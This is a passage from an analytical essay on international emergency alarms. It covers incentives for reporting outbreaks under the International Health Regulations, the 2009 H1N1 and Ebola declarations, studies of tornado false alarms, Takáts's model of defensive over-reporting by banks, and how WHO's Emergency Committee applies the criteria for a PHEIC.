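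Russia's weather service confirmed raised levels near Mayak that November. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied an accident at the plant. When Masson's team published its reconstruction in 2019, no government had yet acknowledged responsibility.

The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents has a gap like the one in Annex 2. It covers only releases across borders that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The concentrations that reached the rest of Europe were too low to harm health, so a government could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone, even though people close to the source would have had more need of a warning.

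Monitoring identified the substance and the probable region, but outsiders could not inspect the plant to find out what had gone wrong. A virus is even harder to trace this way, because radioactive particles reach detectors in other countries within days, while an outbreak can stay inside one country for weeks.

### Limiting the penalty for honesty

Another remedy is to stop other countries from overreacting. Under Article 43 of the Regulations, governments may go beyond WHO's advice, but only on scientific grounds and with measures no more restrictive than necessary. If they refuse entry to travellers or goods, or delay them for more than 24 hours, they must send WHO their reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask them to reconsider but cannot make them.

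Governments have a poor record of following travel recommendations. Worsnop found that close to 25% of states went against them during Ebola, while *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites a count of over 30%. It also describes blanket travel bans at the start of COVID-19 that disregarded the Regulations. Most governments followed the Ebola advice by either count, but a country can suffer badly even if only its main trading partners ignore such advice.

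Help or compensation would reduce a government's losses from reporting without relying on every other government's restraint. In the earlier example, a government that would lose 5 from either error reported only when the chance of an emergency reached 50%, while the other parties wanted it to report at 4.8%. To close that gap, they would have to refund 95% of its loss from a needless report, reducing that loss from 5 to 0.25. Penalties alone would have to add 95 to the government's loss from staying silent about a real emergency, even if it were certain to be caught.

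*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) also considers medical and financial assistance, and restrictions that other countries impose out of fear before an outbreak is confirmed. Such restrictions can reduce the additional harm a country faces from reporting, because it is already suffering much of that harm. But they would also hurt many countries that have no outbreak.

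Meningitis reporting in Africa suggests that governments report outbreaks less when they expect restrictions to follow and more when they expect aid. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examines reports to WHO from 54 countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the Hajj in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and reporting fell. After a large epidemic in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and more reports came from countries that had not reported before. The epidemic may also have improved surveillance, so the vaccine scheme may not explain the whole increase.

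A scheme that rewards governments for reporting could encourage them to exaggerate. Vaccines are less likely to do this than cash, because a government without an outbreak has little use for emergency doses. Compensation for lost trade would be harder to run, because someone would have to separate losses caused by foreign restrictions from those caused by the disease.

### What changed in September 2025

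The amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 made three modest changes to reporting:

- A government that lacks enough information to complete the Annex 2 chart "should" now keep WHO advised. Previously it "may" have done so.
- If a government refuses WHO's offer to collaborate and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share its information with other countries. This too replaced "may".
- Annex 2 now specifically mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

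The last change fits the Wuhan outbreak closely, but such a cluster by itself only obliges officials to work through the four questions, not to notify. The old text already covered events of unknown cause. The questions, the need for two yes answers and the 24-hour limit are unchanged.

The amendments include no compensation for countries that report. They require WHO to work to improve access to vaccines and other health products, but only after its head has declared a PHEIC, so a government that reports early and contains its outbreak gains nothing from that provision. The new financing mechanism coordinates existing funds but has no money of its own. The amendments also let WHO's head help an affected country consult a country that has imposed restrictions on it, but they don't let WHO or the new implementation committee overrule a ban.

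Eleven countries rejected the amendments, including Germany, Brazil and the United States. Seven did so because they first needed their parliaments' approval. The earlier wording still applies to a country while its rejection stands.

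## Does an alarm that seems excessive weaken the next one?

After learning late about SARS, WHO learned early about a new influenza virus in April 2009 and raised the alarm within days. Critics then accused it of frightening the world over a mild disease. An alarm that seems excessive does harm beyond the money wasted on it if such criticism makes officials hesitate next time, or if governments and the public stop responding.

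### The influenza alarm of 2009

The new virus, a strain of H1N1, first came to light in Mexico and the United States. A committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed what followed in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It gives these dates:

- On 25 April 2009 WHO's head, Margaret Chan, convened an Emergency Committee and declared the first PHEIC under the revised Regulations.
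- On 27 April she raised WHO's separate pandemic alert from Phase 3 to Phase 4, and two days later to Phase 5.
- On 11 June she declared Phase 6, a pandemic. Two days earlier the count had stood at 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries.
- On 10 August 2010 she ended both the pandemic phase and the PHEIC, which had lasted 472 days.

The phases measured how widely the virus had spread, not how ill it made people. When Chan announced the highest of the six phases on 11 June, she said that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity and that most patients had mild symptoms. But Keiji Fukuda, one of her assistant directors-general, had admitted to reporters that people would naturally take a higher phase to mean greater danger.

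Declaring Phase 6, the top step, also cost money because some governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared it. The first doses were ready in late September, and by the time supplies were plentiful, public interest had faded in some countries. Most people also needed only one dose instead of the expected two, so some governments had unused stock. Britain spent about £1 billion on drugs and vaccines, according to *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting*.

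### The charges against WHO

Some critics said WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that a mild virus would qualify. A document on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread. WHO then altered some of its online documents without notice or explanation. The Fineberg committee concluded that WHO was trying to make its descriptions consistent with the definition it had always intended. It also found that the unannounced edits invited suspicion, and that WHO made this worse by being slow to admit its part in the confusion.

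Other critics objected to secrecy. WHO withheld the names of the Emergency Committee's 15 members until the emergency was over, to protect them from lobbying. In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter, which reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic drugs had done paid work for the companies that made them. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites the investigation and goes further, saying that conflicts of interest were apparently why WHO encouraged governments to stockpile antiviral drugs.

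Later that month the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the seriousness of the pandemic. The Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, complained of wasted public money, unjustified fear and possible industry influence. It also predicted that the lack of openness would reduce confidence in health authorities' advice, which "may prove disastrous" in a more severe pandemic.

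### What the Fineberg committee found

The committee interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, read internal documents without restriction, and found no evidence for the most serious charge, that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. A sceptic might discount that finding because WHO's head had proposed the review and WHO staff assisted it, but the timing of the declaration is harder to dismiss. A WHO working for vaccine makers would have declared Phase 6 as early as it could. Instead, it waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, after several governments had pleaded with it in May to hold off. Of the nine Emergency Committee members and advisers who answered the reviewers' questions, some thought the declaration had come too late and none suggested it was premature.

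The committee also credited WHO with convening its experts within 48 hours, producing the first candidate vaccine virus within 32 days and sending more than 3 million courses of antiviral drugs to 72 countries. But its list of shortcomings was long:

- WHO had no consistent and understandable measure of severity.
- Its scale had more phases than there were different responses to them.
- It managed conflicts of interest poorly. Five Emergency Committee members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts, which WHO judged too minor to exclude anyone but did not publish until August 2010.
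- Chan consulted only three of the Emergency Committee's members before moving to Phase 5.
- WHO stopped its routine press conferences on the pandemic after declaring Phase 6, just when the public most needed an explanation.
- It answered attacks on its integrity too weakly, and did not acknowledge that some of the criticism was legitimate.

Most of these failings concern how WHO explained its decisions, and correcting them would not have required a higher threshold for the alarm.

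### Was it a false alarm?

By the end of August 2010, WHO had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths, far fewer than people expect of a pandemic. But doctors test only a minority of people who die of influenza, and many die of a later bacterial infection or an existing illness that the virus made worse. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* therefore warns against comparing confirmed deaths with the tolls of earlier pandemics, which researchers estimated from the total rise in deaths.

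Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013) made such an estimate with WHO funding in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*. They used death records from 20 countries with about 35% of the world's population to measure how far respiratory deaths rose when the virus was circulating. They then projected the results to other countries using factors such as income, age structure and the number of doctors. Their estimate of deaths for the last nine months of 2009 is 7 to 11 times the confirmed count.

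| | Pandemic, April–December 2009 | Average earlier influenza season |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory deaths | 123,000–203,000 | 148,000–249,000 |
| Share of deaths under age 65 | 62–85% | 19% |
| Deaths under age 65 | about 117,000 | about 40,000 |

The 2009 pandemic thus killed about as many people as ordinary influenza does, but roughly three times as many people under 65. It was much milder than the pandemics of 1968, which killed about a million people, and 1918, which killed about 50 million. Some later estimates of deaths in ordinary seasons are higher, which would make 2009 milder by comparison. *Global mortality associated with seasonal influenza epidemics* (Paget, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 study that estimated up to 650,000 respiratory deaths a year.

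The death rate also varied greatly between countries. About 5 in every 100,000 people died in Mexico and Argentina, compared with 0.3 in France, Germany and Spain. The Council of Europe's parliamentarians were judging the pandemic from the region it had harmed least.

The alarm was correct as a statement that a new virus was spreading across the world and needed a coordinated response. It would have been false as a forecast of mass death, but WHO did not make that forecast in June. US presidential advisers came closer to doing so in August 2009, when they described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate.

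Hindsight also makes the early evidence look more reassuring than it was. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. Leung and Nicoll (2010), in *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, argue that such decisions must be judged on the best evidence available at the time. By that standard, the declarations were justified. The large vaccine orders are more debatable because governments had tied them in advance to a measure of spread.

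### Did the criticism delay the alarm over Ebola?

WHO announced an outbreak of Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014. By the end of that month, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had called the outbreak's geographical spread unprecedented, and in June it said the outbreak was out of control. Chan convened an Emergency Committee on 6 August and declared a PHEIC on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement. More than 900 people had died by then, and the epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

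Several commentators have suggested that the attacks over influenza had made WHO cautious. The order of events is consistent with this, and Chan and Fukuda held senior posts throughout. But this evidence is circumstantial, and there are several other explanations for the delay.

Internal WHO documents from June 2014, which the Associated Press obtained and reported in March 2015, show officials discussing whether to declare an emergency. They worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. These fears concerned the consequences for West Africa rather than the risk of WHO being wrong again. The 2009 H1N1 outbreak may still have contributed to these fears, because Mexico had lost flights and pork exports after reporting the virus promptly.

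WHO was also less able to respond. After the financial crisis it had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half, from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15. Its staff had experience only of Ebola outbreaks in remote areas, which had ended within months and involved at most 425 people. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, reported in July 2015 that WHO lacked the capacity and culture to handle emergencies. The panel said it was still unclear why the early warnings had not led to an adequate response.

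Two other facts count against the theory. Chan declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, while Ebola was spreading, so she had not become unwilling to use the power. WHO was also sparing with declarations before the criticism reached its height. The Fineberg committee listed a 2009 Nipah virus outbreak in Bangladesh among the events that WHO could have declared emergencies but had not, and it attributed the high threshold to the work that a declaration involves. Polio was an easier case, though, because WHO had decades of experience with the disease and a large eradication programme in place. Fear of criticism may therefore still have played some part over Ebola, but nobody has shown that it was a main cause.

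The effect on the public is also uncertain. After 2009, an Italian health official reported low uptake of influenza vaccine, particularly among people at risk. *Low adherence to influenza vaccination campaigns* asks whether the pandemic was to blame, but a decline in one country can have many causes. Tornado warnings provide better evidence because forecasters issue them often enough for researchers to compare places with many false alarms to places with few.

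### What tornado warnings show

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that forecasters confirm no tornado in the warned area while the warning is in effect. This share, called the false alarm ratio, varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 hurt more people where the recent false alarm ratio was higher. After allowing for factors such as the storm's strength and how much warning residents had, they found that a typical increase in the ratio (one standard deviation) was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

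The analysis uses deaths and injuries, the outcomes that matter, and does not rely on people's memories or guesses about how they behaved. But the data do not show what individual residents did when they heard the warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the analysis missed, such as how quickly people can reach a solid building.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of winter nights whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt needlessly. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding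 the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their compliance and their decisions.

An experiment like this can establish cause and effect, but the participants were not in danger. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned people who had received real warnings. In the summer of 2016 they ran four surveys with 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states and matched the answers to official records for each person's county.

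The respondents thought that about 39% of warnings in their area were false. The actual average in their counties was about 87%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates. The actual rate also did not predict whether they said they had taken action, such as sheltering, after a past alert. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each percentage point. When asked how they would respond to a false alarm, 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning.

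These results are weaker evidence against alert fatigue than they seem. People who take tornadoes seriously may both act on warnings and notice the false ones, which would produce the surprising link between the two even if false alarms encouraged no one. The surveys also relied on people's own reports of what they had done or would do. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation to reveal an effect.

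Other studies disagree too. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people across the country and, like Lim and colleagues, found that the actual false alarm ratio did not predict what people believed about it. But they also found that people in counties with a higher ratio were less likely to take protective action. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service.

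Alert fatigue is therefore probably real, but it doesn't always occur and isn't large enough to appear in every study. The finding on missed tornadoes matters as much for policy, because a forecaster who raises the threshold for warnings to protect the service's credibility may lose some of it when a tornado arrives without warning. The National Weather Service has since taken that risk, and after 2012 its false alarm ratio fell, along with the share of tornadoes it warned of and the length of notice it gave. The full headline of the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* also raises the question of whether the change is saving lives anyway.

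### Would diplomats react in the same way?

None of these studies tested diplomats, and there are reasons to expect diplomats to respond differently. A resident who hears a siren has minutes to decide and little other information. A government has days, its own experts and often its own intelligence, so it can judge each alarm on the evidence and rely less on the caller's record. It also pays people to attend meetings, which makes it less likely to ignore an invitation altogether.

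Other differences could make fatigue worse. Diplomats deal with the same few callers for years and remember who misled them. Acting on an alarm may mean sanctions or a closed border, a much heavier burden than sheltering in a basement for an hour. A government that never wanted to act can also use past false alarms as an excuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from real fatigue.

There are usually too few emergency meetings to show whether an alarm that seems excessive weakens the next one. More than half the members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not attend the 2022 meeting on Ukrainian laboratories, but it was only the second of its kind in 25 years, so fatigue with such meetings can't explain their absence.

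Professionals can also miss a real alarm because they receive more reports than they can examine, even if they trust the people who raise it as much as before. Banks and the police have had this problem for decades.

### When penalties produce too many reports

Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that might be money laundering, and can face heavy fines if they miss one. In 2006 the economist Előd Takáts, then at Princeton, worked out how such fines can backfire. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a single transaction in five steps:

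1. The transaction is either legal or laundering. Only the customer knows which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a signal, suspicious or not suspicious, which is usually right but sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to report the transaction, which costs it a little staff time.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal behind it. It then decides how hard to investigate, and puts more effort into transactions that are more likely to be laundering.
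5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It imposes no fine for a needless report.

Suppose that the bank has monitored a transaction and found nothing suspicious. Let q be the remaining probability that it is laundering, I the probability that the government would uncover this without a report, F the fine and c the cost of reporting. Silence has an expected cost of q × I × F, so the bank reports anyway if

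**q × I × F > c**

Because q is never zero, a large enough fine makes the bank report even transactions that look innocent. If the bank reports every transaction, a report carries no information.

A hypothetical example shows how much the government can lose. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank flags 90 of the 100 laundering cases and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 legal ones. Suppose also that when the government puts in its best level of effort, its chance of uncovering laundering is 1.6 times the probability that the transaction is laundering.

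| | Bank reports only suspicious transactions | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of uncovering a reported laundering case | 80% | 16% |
| Laundering cases uncovered | 72 | 16 |

The government would also uncover 16 cases if the bank reported nothing. Reporting everything is worse for society than reporting nothing, because the bank has paid for monitoring and a thousand reports that helped nobody.

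The fine can also be too low for the bank to bother monitoring. In this example, if monitoring costs the bank as much as filing one report, it is worthwhile only when the fine is at least about 670 times that cost. Above about 4,200 times that cost, the bank reports everything.

More surprisingly, the model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government more worried about laundering investigates more transactions, including ones that no bank has reported. This raises I, which gives the bank more reason to report, so a fine that used to be about right may now be high enough to make it report everything.

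### Does the evidence support the model?

US trends after the attacks of September 2001 fit this pattern. Fines by the agency that collects the reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions in which laundering was the main charge peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained of "defensive filing" by institutions that reported customers regardless of suspicion.

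Trends like these can't show that over-reporting caused the decline. Prosecutors may have moved to other work after 2001, and reports can help in cases where laundering is not the main charge. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant.

Evidence from Italy is more favourable to enforcement. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected and uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks that had been reporting too little may bring in useful information, which is consistent with the model as long as the pressure stays moderate. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*,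 dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) argue on theoretical grounds that a system that makes fewer errors of both kinds may also deter less laundering.

The same danger arises when a treaty penalises silence. In the earlier example of a government with an outbreak, a penalty of 95 was just enough to make the government report at a 4.8% chance of an emergency, the threshold the other parties wanted. A penalty ten times as large would lower the threshold to about 0.5%, and the secretariat would receive many more reports about harmless events.

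Takáts suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report, which the authorities could return to the industry as a whole. The fee would make sense where reporters lose almost nothing by reporting. It would be a mistake for disease outbreaks, where the prospect of travel and trade bans already strongly discourages reporting.

### Keeping later alarms credible

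The remedy with the best experimental support is to state how likely the event is, which LeClerc and Joslyn tested in their work on road salting. It also addresses why reports lose their value in Takáts's model, where a bank can't say how strongly it suspects a transaction. A government that could write "5% likely" on one report and "60%" on another could send both without the first obscuring the second. The parties would have to check these figures against later events, since a government that feared a penalty could put a high number on every report.

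Epidemic alerts should give separate figures for likelihood and severity. The 2009 scale measured only spread, and the public took it as a measure of severity. Leung and Nicoll similarly advise officials to distinguish what could happen, which they should prepare for, from what is most likely to happen. With separate figures, governments could make large purchases depend on severity as well as spread, so that declaring an alarm early would not commit anyone to buying vaccine for a mild disease.

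The evidence for explaining a needless alarm afterwards is less direct. People surveyed by Lim and colleagues reported much more relief and gratitude after a tornado warning proved false than during the warning, and no more anger. They are therefore likely to be receptive if an official promptly explains why the warning was reasonable, although the surveys did not test explanations. By contrast, WHO held fewer press conferences and kept its advisers' names secret in 2009 and 2010, and critics supplied their own explanations.

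Ending an alert promptly limits the burden it imposes and shows that the people in charge are still looking at the evidence. The Council of Europe's parliamentarians complained that WHO had not revised its position quickly. But ending an alert early has risks too. By the summer of 2009 it was clear that most cases were mild, yet in the northern hemisphere most of that year's deaths came in November and December. A fixed review date is safer than a rule that ends the alert when cases fall. WHO's temporary recommendations already expire after three months unless its head renews them. If the declaration itself expired too, WHO would have to give fresh reasons each time it extended the alert.

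## Does leaving the decision to experts keep politics out?

Governments decide whether the Human Rights Council holds a special session, and both main groups of governments that call sessions have done so selectively. Under the International Health Regulations, one official, the Director-General of WHO, decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) after taking advice from a committee of independent experts. A declaration requires no signatures, and no government can veto it. But the experts have repeatedly weighed matters that the criteria for a PHEIC don't mention, such as travel bans, stigma and the need for attention.

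### How WHO declares an emergency

An event is a PHEIC if it meets three criteria:

- It is extraordinary.
- It poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease.
- It potentially requires a coordinated international response.

The Regulations don't define "extraordinary", and the word "potentially" makes the last criterion easy to meet.

Under Article 12, a Director-General who thinks an event is a PHEIC must consult the affected country. If the country agrees, the Emergency Committee advises on temporary recommendations, the non-binding advice on screening, travel and similar matters that accompanies a declaration. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. Until 2026, Directors-General always convened the committee before declaring a PHEIC.

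The Director-General picks the committee from a standing roster of experts, and at least one member should be a nominee of the affected country. The committee acts as a filter, but its advice is not binding. The Director-General must consider it alongside information from the affected country, the Annex 2 chart, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with international traffic.

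### Ebola in the Congo, 2018–19

An Ebola outbreak came to light in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in August 2018. The committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and advised against a declaration each time. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed its advice.

By the June meeting the virus had reached Uganda. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025, *BMC Public Health*) quotes the committee's reasoning. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and that the Ugandan cases were international spread, but concluded that formal recommendations would not improve the response. The third criterion is whether an event may need international coordination, but the committee had instead considered whether a declaration would help. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland,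 told reporters that there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might restrict travel and trade.

A month later the committee changed its advice, and Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 July 2019. More than 1,600 people had died by then. The main stated reason was a first case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people on the Rwandan border. WHO also said in its announcement that it was time for the world "to take notice and redouble our efforts", although a need for attention isn't one of the criteria for a PHEIC.

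The case in Goma doesn't by itself explain the committee's change of position. It did make further spread more likely, since the city has an international airport. But Goma is in the DRC, the disease had already crossed the border into Uganda, and the committee had previously called the risk of regional spread very high.

### COVID-19, January 2020

The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus and was split. It found that the virus was spreading between people, but some members thought it was too early for a declaration and cited its "restrictive and binary nature". WHO could either declare a PHEIC or not, with no intermediate level. The committee met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. Confirmed cases had risen more than tenfold in the week between the meetings, and the committee pointed to the additional cases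 outside China.

Jee (2020), a member of the committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to alarm countries with weak public health systems so that they would prepare promptly. Another was to give WHO a framework for helping them. Neither purpose is among the criteria for a declaration, but both are ordinary reasons for raising an alarm.

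The US government later accused WHO of deferring to China. The week's delay is consistent with that, but also with honest disagreement among scientists about an outbreak only a few weeks old, and the published statements don't show which explanation is right. The delay probably did less harm than governments' inaction after the declaration. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had requested, called February 2020 a lost month because so many governments did little.

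### Mpox, 2022

Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, spread to dozens of countries in the spring of 2022, mainly among men who have sex with men. In June the committee advised against a declaration. At its second meeting, in July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 23 July, after concluding that the event met all three criteria. According to Hemmat and colleagues, no Director-General had overruled the committee before.

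Both sides on the committee went beyond the criteria. Opponents feared that a declaration would increase stigma and discrimination against gay and bisexual men. They also noted that few patients became severely ill, which has some bearing on whether an event is extraordinary. Supporters cited a moral duty to use every available tool to help a community that HIV had affected early and severely. At the third meeting, some members argued that the criteria were inadequate for the decision.

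Leaving the decision to experts doesn't necessarily keep politics out. Here Tedros, a former foreign minister of Ethiopia, based his decision on the criteria, while the scientists advising him debated social consequences. Those consequences may have deserved weight, but expertise in viruses doesn't qualify someone to assess discrimination.

### What the committees' statements reveal

Two studies have examined the statements that WHO publishes after committee meetings. Mullen and colleagues (2020) analysed 66 of them, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the first weeks of COVID-19, and found that committees often failed to say which criteria an event had met, or why.

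Hemmat and colleagues extended the work to 101 statements from ten committees, covering April 2009 to November 2023. Seven of the committees dealt with events that became PHEICs. One researcher coded each document by hand without preset categories, and all the researchers then agreed on the main themes. The team confirmed that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently, as in these examples.

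| Consideration | One decision | Another decision |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from person to person | MERS, 2013–15: no declaration, partly for lack of established human-to-human transmission | COVID-19, 23 January 2020: human-to-human transmission, but no declaration |
| Cases in more than one country | Ebola, 2014: a reason to declare | Ebola, June 2019: cases in Uganda, but no declaration |
| Whether the event is extraordinary | Influenza, 2010: the emergency ended because the event no longer was | Ebola, June 2019: extraordinary, but no declaration |

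Some of the contrasting decisions in the table are consistent with each other. An event must meet all three criteria, so a committee can treat transmission between people as necessary but not sufficient. The Ebola decision of June 2019 is harder to defend, because the committee accepted that Ebola met the first two criteria and did not explain why the outbreak needed no international coordination.

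The second study also found that the statements improved. They averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and began to include conflict-of-interest declarations and a section on the committee's deliberations. The 2022 mpox statements were the first to discuss all three criteria clearly and substantively. But the improvement was inconsistent. The statement that ended the mpox emergency in May 2023 contained no similar discussion, and a late COVID-19 statement had justified continuing the emergency partly by the need to "maintain global attention".

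Both studies rely on what WHO chose to publish. A committee may have reasoned carefully in 2009 but written little down, or decided first in 2022 and then found criteria to fit. The evidence that explanations improved is therefore stronger than any evidence that decisions did. Outsiders also know little about how members vote or resolve disagreements. Pagotto and Eccleston-Turner (2024), whose work Hemmat and colleagues cite, go further and argue that the process has become so political that factors outside the criteria clearly drive it.

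### Should the committee weigh travel bans?

Aavitsland's reasoning in 2019 has a serious defence. If the travel and trade barriers that follow a declaration do the affected country more harm than the resulting help does good, the declaration hurts the people it is meant to protect. Trade bans can also slow the delivery of supplies and drive travellers to unmonitored border crossings. The Regulations partly support this view, since their stated purpose includes avoiding unnecessary interference with traffic and trade, and the risk of such interference is among the matters the Director-General must consider.

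Critics reply that the list doesn't add a fourth criterion. The text doesn't say whether the risk of interference should count for or against a declaration, and in Annex 2 expected restrictions are a reason for a government to report an event. The Regulations also let WHO issue temporary recommendations to limit bans, but only after a declaration. If WHO withholds the declaration to prevent bans, it therefore gives up its formal means of advising against them.

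The strongest objection is that if the committee keeps quiet whenever it fears an overreaction, other governments can't tell whether an outbreak is minor or whether the committee thinks it is serious but expects them to overreact. The countries most likely to ignore WHO's advice also gain influence over when it raises the alarm.

Bans do harm, as the defence says, but that harm should be weighed in the recommendations and in aid to the affected country. A committee that still thinks the harm decisive should say that the event meets the criteria but that it advises against a declaration, so that governments at least receive the warning.

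### The case for an intermediate alert

When a declaration is all or nothing, a committee with incomplete evidence has to choose between a full alarm and none. In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert.

The earlier calculation helps show how such a level could reduce losses. It assigned a loss of 1 to a needless full alarm and 20 to a missed emergency, which gave a threshold of 4.8%. Suppose WHO could also issue an intermediate alert, which causes a loss of 0.2 if it proves needless and halves the loss from a real emergency to 10.

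| Chance that the emergency is real | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 2.0% | No alert |
| 2.0% to 7.4% | Intermediate alert |
| Above 7.4% | Full alarm |

An intermediate alert helps most at the old threshold, where the chance of an emergency is 4.8%. The expected loss there is 0.67 with an intermediate alert, about 30% lower than the 0.95 expected with either a full alarm or none.

Clare Wenham, a global health scholar at the London School of Economics, and her colleagues objected to proposals for a traffic-light scheme. They argued that extra levels would leave the decision political and spread the dispute across more boundaries. The example supports their view, since it has two thresholds instead of one, and a government that fears travel bans could fight over both.

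But a mistake in any one of those disputes would do less harm. With a single threshold, failing to raise the alarm for an event one percentage point above it adds 0.21 to the expected loss. With two thresholds, the same mistake adds about 0.10 at the lower one and 0.11 at the upper one. Adding levels can therefore reduce the harm from mistakes even if it leads to more disputes.

This calculation assumes that other governments respond in proportion to the alert level. If they closed their borders at amber as readily as at red, a needless amber alert would do as much damage as a needless red one, while a warranted amber alert would prevent only half as much harm as a red one. WHO would then never have a good reason to issue an amber alert. Governments might also ignore amber altogether.

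### A higher level instead

During the negotiations on amending the Regulations, states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC. They added a level at the top instead. Since 19 September 2025 the Director-General has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", a PHEIC due to a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
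- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The public understands the new level's name, unlike "PHEIC". The new level does not directly help when a committee thinks a PHEIC is premature, which was the problem in January 2020. It may help indirectly, because a PHEIC is now only the second-highest alert and may look less drastic.

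Hemmat and colleagues warn that the new conditions overlap with the old criteria. A committee will have to distinguish "wide geographical spread" from "international spread", a phrase that committees have applied inconsistently for years. They suggest reserving "extraordinary" for pandemic emergencies and using "unusual or unexpected" for other PHEICs. This change would probably require another amendment.

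The stakes at the upper boundary may also grow, because the Director-General's decision will have legal effects under the Pandemic Agreement too, for countries that join it. WHO's members adopted that separate treaty in 2025. The top influenza phase had a similar effect in 2009, when it activated vaccine contracts.

The eleven countries that rejected the amendments have not accepted the new level. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines were waiting for their parliaments. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons, mainly concern for their sovereignty. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. Tedros replied that the decision was based on "inaccuracies" and that the United States had been active in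 negotiating the text, according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*.

If WHO declared a pandemic emergency, the legal position of these countries would be uncertain. This would matter less in practice, because every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC, a status they have accepted since 2007.

### Mpox again, and Ebola in 2026

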